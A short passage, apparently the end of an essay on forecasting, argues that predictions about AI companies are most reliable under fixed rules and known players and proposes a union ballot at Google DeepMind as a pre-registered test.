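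Forecasts about AI companies should therefore be most reliable where the rules are fixed and the players are known. The ballot that two unions have requested at Google DeepMind would be a good test of this. An analyst could publish estimates of the staff's payoffs and a predicted result before the vote, and could not adjust either afterwards.
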